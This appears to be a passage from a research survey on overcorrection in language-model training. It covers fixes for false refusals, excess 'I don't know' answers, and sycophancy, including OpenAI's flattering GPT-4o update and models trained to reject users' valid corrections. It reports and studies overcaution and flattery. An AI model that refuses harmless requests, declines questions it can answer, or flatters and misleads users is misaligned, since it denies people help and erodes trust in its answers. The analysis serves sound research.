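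This happened with more than six harmful prompts for every matched harmless one, whereas equal numbers had failed to restore balance with jailbreaks. The task was narrower, and the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. The loss also differed: the model learned to refuse by imitation, but on harmless prompts it was penalised for any change from the original model's probabilities, which directly protects its earlier tendency to answer.

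The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen's own answers to general harmless prompts replaced another model's, though unsafe answers rose modestly. The two sets of prompts were nearly identical, but the researchers had also checked the new answers for refusals, so the gain may not come from the source alone.

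### Reasoning before refusing

The remedies so far add harmless prompts, but in *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the refusals instead. They trained 15 models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests. The new version of the data put a short piece of reasoning about the request before each refusal, while the baseline left the reasoning out.

Llama 2 70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts after ordinary training and 96% after training with reasoning written by GPT-4. It complied with at most 1% of harmful requests in both cases. Reasoning that the models wrote themselves helped less, and in the smaller Gemma 2 9B it raised compliance with one set of harmful requests from 7% to 10%. GPT-4's reasoning lowered it to 3%.

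Si and colleagues got a smaller effect without any training by asking existing chatbots to reason before they answered. One version of Llama 2 went from answering 84% of the harmless prompts to 94%. The chatbot could evidently distinguish many of these requests from harmful ones, but had been refusing before it did so. Reasoning first requires extra text, and therefore more computation, whenever a request looks sensitive.

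The table below compares the five remedies. Each row shows the change from that study's own baseline, and the tests and judges differ between rows, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their improvements.

| Remedy | What it adds | False refusals | Harmful requests with a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FalseReject*, Llama 3 8B | 1,300 borderline prompts with structured answers | 55% → 35% | 5% → 4% |
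| Karaman and colleagues, Phi-3 7B | 2,013 pairs against false refusals, 166 against unsafe answers | 45% → 15% | 1.5% → 2.1% |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Qwen2.5 7B | A contrastive stage with 250 borderline and 500 harmful prompts | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen3 8B | About 5,000 matched political prompts | 33% → 4% | 8% → 12% |
| Si and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Reasoning before 200 refusals | 36% → 4% | 1% → 1% |

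The only remedy that clearly reduced safety is the one that worked closest to the boundary, where harmful and harmless requests are hardest to tell apart. The others were mostly tested on harmful requests that are easy to recognise. Their small reductions in safety might therefore be larger on requests with disguised intentions, as they were in the jailbreak experiment.

### Setting the threshold after training

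All these methods fix the balance during training, so a developer who wants a more or less cautious chatbot has to train it again. To avoid this, *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting every answer in the fine-tuning data with a special marker that shows whether it is a refusal or a normal response. The trained model assigns a probability to the refusal marker before it writes anything else, and the developer decides how high that probability must be for the chatbot to refuse. With separate markers for different kinds of refusal, the developer can set a different threshold for each.

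In this invented example, the model gives the refusal marker the following probabilities for three harmful and three borderline requests.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Borderline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the chatbot refuses two of the three harmful requests and one of the harmless borderline ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third harmful request. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false refusal but still lets one harmful request through. No threshold gets all six right, because the model gives one harmless request a higher refusal score than one harmful request. The markers let a developer choose which kind of error to reduce, but only better training can reduce both at once.

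A marker at the start of every refusal is also a fixed opening, like "Thank you for asking!" in the experiment on wording, so it may encourage the same reliance on surface cues. If so, the adjustable threshold would partly compensate for a problem that the marker makes worse.

### Replacing the choice between refusing and complying

Some requests have no correct label. A nurse and a poisoner might ask how a toxin affects the body in exactly the same words. Training the chatbot to refuse leaves the nurse without an answer, but training it to answer fully may give the poisoner too much information.

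In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method it used for GPT-5, to deal with such cases. The method rewards the model based on the answer it writes, instead of teaching it to judge the user's intent and then refuse or comply. It penalizes answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Among answers that follow the policy, it gives higher rewards to more helpful ones, and a refusal can get some reward by offering a safe alternative. For the question about the toxin, the best answer might explain symptoms and treatment in general terms and leave out doses.

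A flat refusal of an ambiguous request could be a positive example under refusal training, but the new method scores it below any safe answer that is more useful. Training then lowers the refusal's probability whenever the model also produces such an answer. OpenAI reported that the method improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal training, with the greatest safety gains on requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

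Partial answers also make the false refusal rate harder to interpret, because an answer can be useful and still omit what the user needed, such as the dose a nurse asked for. On the test prompts of *FalseReject*, the largest Llama 3 model fully answered 56% and gave a useful partial answer to a further 18%. Its false refusal rate is 44% if partial answers count as refusals and 25% if they don't.

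## Overcorrection in admitting ignorance and in disagreeing with users

Whether a chatbot should answer a trivia question or admit ignorance depends on what that chatbot knows. Developers therefore can't reuse the same labels for many models, as they can for a request for a phishing email, which is harmful whichever chatbot receives it. When a user disputes a chatbot's answer, the right response also depends on whether the answer was correct. Training has overcorrected in both areas, producing models that decline questions they could answer and models that reject corrections from users who are right.

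### Building data from a model's own mistakes

Language models often give confident wrong answers when they don't know the right one. Before teaching a model to admit ignorance instead, a developer has to find out which questions it can't answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama 2 7B with TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions.

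They had the model answer each question ten times and checked each response for the accepted answer. If all ten were correct, they counted the question as known and used one of the model's correct responses as the training answer. Otherwise they counted it as unknown and used a fixed sentence that admitted ignorance. They then trained the model on both kinds of example with supervised fine-tuning.

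By this definition, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known. The table shows what percentage of all the questions the model answered correctly, and what percentage were unknown questions on which it abstained.

| Method | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
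| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions but also on 43% of the known ones. A test with only unknown questions would not have revealed the abstentions on known ones, just as a test with only harmful requests cannot reveal false refusals.

For DPO, Cheng and colleagues used abstention as the positive example when the model didn't know the answer and as the negative example when it did. This raised correct answers by 10.7 points and lowered justified abstentions by 7.6 points. On a set of real Google searches, where the model knew only a quarter of the answers, DPO lowered the combined rate of correct answers and justified abstentions from 69.9% to 66.5%. DPO seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, which helps less when the model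 knows less.

### Moving the threshold

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is strict. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times. It gets 45 right every time, 15 right seven to nine times, 10 right four to six times, and 10 right one to three times, and it never gets the other 20 right.

| Correct answers required out of ten | Questions to answer | Questions to decline | Decline-to-answer ratio |
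|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 11 to 9 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 1 to 4 |

Changing the threshold therefore changes the ratio of abstentions to answers in this data, the counterpart of the refuse-to-comply ratio, even though the questions stay the same. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold, the trained model gave fewer correct answers and more justified abstentions, and the sum of the two rose. They conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful. However, part of the rise may come from the scoring, because the threshold also determines which abstentions count as justified. In the example above, a model that declined every question would score 55% at the strictest threshold and 20% at the loosest.

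They also combined the data from ten thresholds and put an instruction with a confidence level before each question. Developers can then make the trained model more or less cautious by changing that level, much as with an adjustable refusal marker. At every threshold, this model had a higher sum than one trained for that threshold alone.

Labels made for one model can be wrong for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels from Baichuan2, a Chinese model of the same size, it wrongly declined 36% of all test questions, compared with 19% when trained on its own labels. It answered only 9% correctly. The Baichuan2 labels also marked a larger share of questions as unknown, which explains some of the worse results.

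### Conflicting and outdated labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute excess abstention to two faults in such data. In the first, which they call static conflict, similar questions get different kinds of target response. For example, a model might correctly place O'Hare International Airport in Chicago but wrongly place Chicago Rockford International Airport there too, when it is in Rockford. The training data then keeps the answer to the first question and gives "I don't know" as the answer to the second. The model represents the two questions almost identically, so learning to abstain on one makes it more likely to abstain on the other. Refusals spread from harmful to borderline prompts in a similar way.

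The second fault, dynamic conflict, arises because the labels describe the model before training. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model already had but didn't use reliably. If the model learns to answer a question partway through training, the label still trains it to abstain.

To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly with high certainty, then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. This figure includes small rises, such as from 0.10 to 0.15, so the model may have become able to answer far fewer than 69% of these questions.

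Their method, CRaFT, selects the training data as follows:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity of ten sampled answers.
2. Run the short fine-tuning described above and measure again.
3. Discard questions below the correctness threshold on which the model improved, because their "I don't know" labels may go out of date.
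4. From the rest, keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain answers.

The last step separates the two groups more clearly, but it removes questions that the model gets wrong with great confidence. Users are probably least likely to notice those errors.

The table compares CRaFT for Llama 3 8B with labels based on correctness alone. Both data sets had four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, so the difference in results comes from which questions they contained.

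| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| MMLU | Correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Correctness alone | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Zhu, Ma and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for excess abstention, but in both tests the model abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. It did get better at choosing which questions to decline. On MMLU, the additional abstentions replaced 10.6 points of correct answers and 12.0 points of wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have replaced about three correct answers for every wrong one.

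Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The researchers' own score simplifies to

score = correct − wrong × (initial correct / initial wrong).

For Llama 3 on MMLU, the fraction is about 2, so one wrong answer cancels two correct ones. CRaFT then scores 34.0, compared with 20.4 for the version trained on correctness alone. If a wrong answer cancelled only one correct answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3. With that smaller penalty, the untrained model would score 33.6 on TriviaQA, slightly ahead of both trained versions. Extra caution might suit a medical chatbot but not one that answers trivia questions.

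Each of the two fixes raised Llama 3's MMLU score when used alone. But selecting by certainty without the other fix lowered the model's TriviaQA score from 18.8 to 12.8, so the evidence for static conflict is weaker on that benchmark.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

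OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

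Whether training reinforces flattery depends on the effective weight of the thumbs data. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 3 points more. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training reinforces flattery. OpenAI gives no actual weights and calls its assessment early, so we can't tell from its account how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

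OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so a preference for flattery could influence both the training and the test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users liked it.

Sycophancy may also come from data other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that even preference data on neutral subjects can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which model generated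 the data.

### Data in which the user is always right, or always wrong

A model can also learn to agree with users from data that contains no wrong answers. In an experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), users proposed correct solutions to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise and confirm them. Because the users were always right, the data didn't distinguish confirming correct solutions from confirming whatever the user proposed, and the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of data to produce a sycophantic model.

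Training only on examples of mistaken users could instead teach a model to disagree with users who are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example of this error: a user correctly believes that 18 − 12 is 6, and the model answers 5. The earlier *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) didn't test for this error. It checked whether models rejected incorrect sums but not whether they accepted correct ones, because small models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when no user gave an opinion.

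Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, later tested how models given that kind of training respond to valid corrections. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, then had the user hesitantly suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted it in only 27% to 47% of cases. The comparison has no figures for the same models without training or special prompting, so it doesn't show how much of this resistance the training caused. Models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, accepted it in 65% to 80% of cases.

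Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for each correct answer later in that branch of the debate. They then paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones as positive and negative examples for DPO.

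The researchers trained one version of each model only on cases of resisting a wrong argument, another only on cases of accepting a right one, and a third on a balanced mixture. Resistance cases were more common, so they discarded some to balance the mixture. Half of the test cases were challenges to a correct answer, and the other half were corrections of a wrong one.

| Training | Mistral 7B: kept correct answer | Mistral 7B: accepted correction | Llama 3.1 70B: kept correct answer | Llama 3.1 70B: accepted correction |
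|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| Resistance only | 65% | 22% | 51% | 14% |
| Acceptance only | 21% | 63% | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 53% | 59% | 80% | 69% |

Training on resistance alone made both models much worse at accepting corrections. It also didn't help the larger model keep its correct answers, and in some training runs that model stopped answering questions altogether. Balanced training improved both abilities in the larger model. In Mistral, the smaller model, it more than doubled resistance but lowered acceptance of corrections by 6 points.

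In a separate test, a user simply replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced version stayed at 73%. With resistance-only training, accuracy fell by less than half a point, but it started at only 44%, a problem that the size of the drop alone would not have revealed.

### Pressure without evidence, and evidence

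Evidence, rather than another party's opinion, can be a good reason to change an answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the two separately. In the pressure test, the model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the evidence test, the model had answered wrongly and received a reference note supporting the correct answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's view.

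They applied DPO to four models, using data from four question sets. Training the models to resist pressure made them yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence in at least one of the two presentations. Some of these declines were as small as 1.2 points, but in five cases a measure fell by more than 10 points. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often on a fact-checking task, but also corrected itself in response to neutral evidence 54 points less often.

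Adding examples of justified corrections removed that damage. On the same task, the jointly trained Llama gave in 26 points less often and used neutral evidence about 1 point more often than before training. The added examples worked less reliably elsewhere. In 7 of the 16 jointly trained combinations, one measure improved while another got worse. Qwen3 8B, which gave in least before training, gave in more often on all four tasks after being trained only to resist pressure.

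The joint data combined all the available pairs, so the mix differed between models. Llama 3.1 had 336 pairs about resisting pressure and 875 about using evidence, while Qwen3 had 1,006 and 786. The experiment therefore doesn't show what ratio of the two would be good.

The evidence that training against sycophancy causes overcorrection is still limited. These experiments tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions with one correct answer, and the challenges came from scripts or other models instead of real users. None compared a series of ratios between cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong. The results support including both kinds of case in training, but they don't show what the proportion should be.

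### When the same words need different responses

Like false refusals, these failures arose when one-sided data let a surface feature predict the desired response, and one-sided tests missed the resulting errors. Including the opposite case usually helped. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses matched prompts, pairing a user who believes a wrong answer to each trivia question with one who believes the correct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree every time.

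The main difference is that wording distinguishes a request about killing a Python process from one about killing a person, while "Are you sure?" reads the same whether the model's last answer was right or wrong. The model therefore has to judge the answers themselves.

The balanced Llama 3.1 8B model of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues seems to have learned to choose whichever answer it rates as more probable. The probabilities it assigned to its original answer and to the alternative predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. But this strategy can only be as good as the model's knowledge. If the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one, it will reject a user's valid correction for the same reason that it rejects mistaken ones.

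The correct label for an "I don't know" answer can also change, because a model may learn the missing fact during the same training that teaches it to admit ignorance. Developers therefore have to rebuild these examples for each model, and perhaps during training as well. Examples of refusing a request for bank passwords don't have this problem, because the refusal remains right after the model learns more.

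A low rate of agreement with users is hard to interpret. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave frontier models suggestions that contradicted their answers. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also made much less use of good information.

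Instructions to resist users had a similar side effect. In the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested, the drop in agreement with users correlated at 0.87 with the drop in agreement with reliable sources. *SWAY* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy made two Claude models disagree with users more. Both results concern instructions rather than training, so they show only that the two behaviours are hard to separate in current models.

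Common measures of sycophancy can't detect overcorrection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive changes (correct answer to wrong) from progressive changes (wrong answer to correct) and concentrates on the regressive kind. A model that never changed its answer would have a perfect regressive score.
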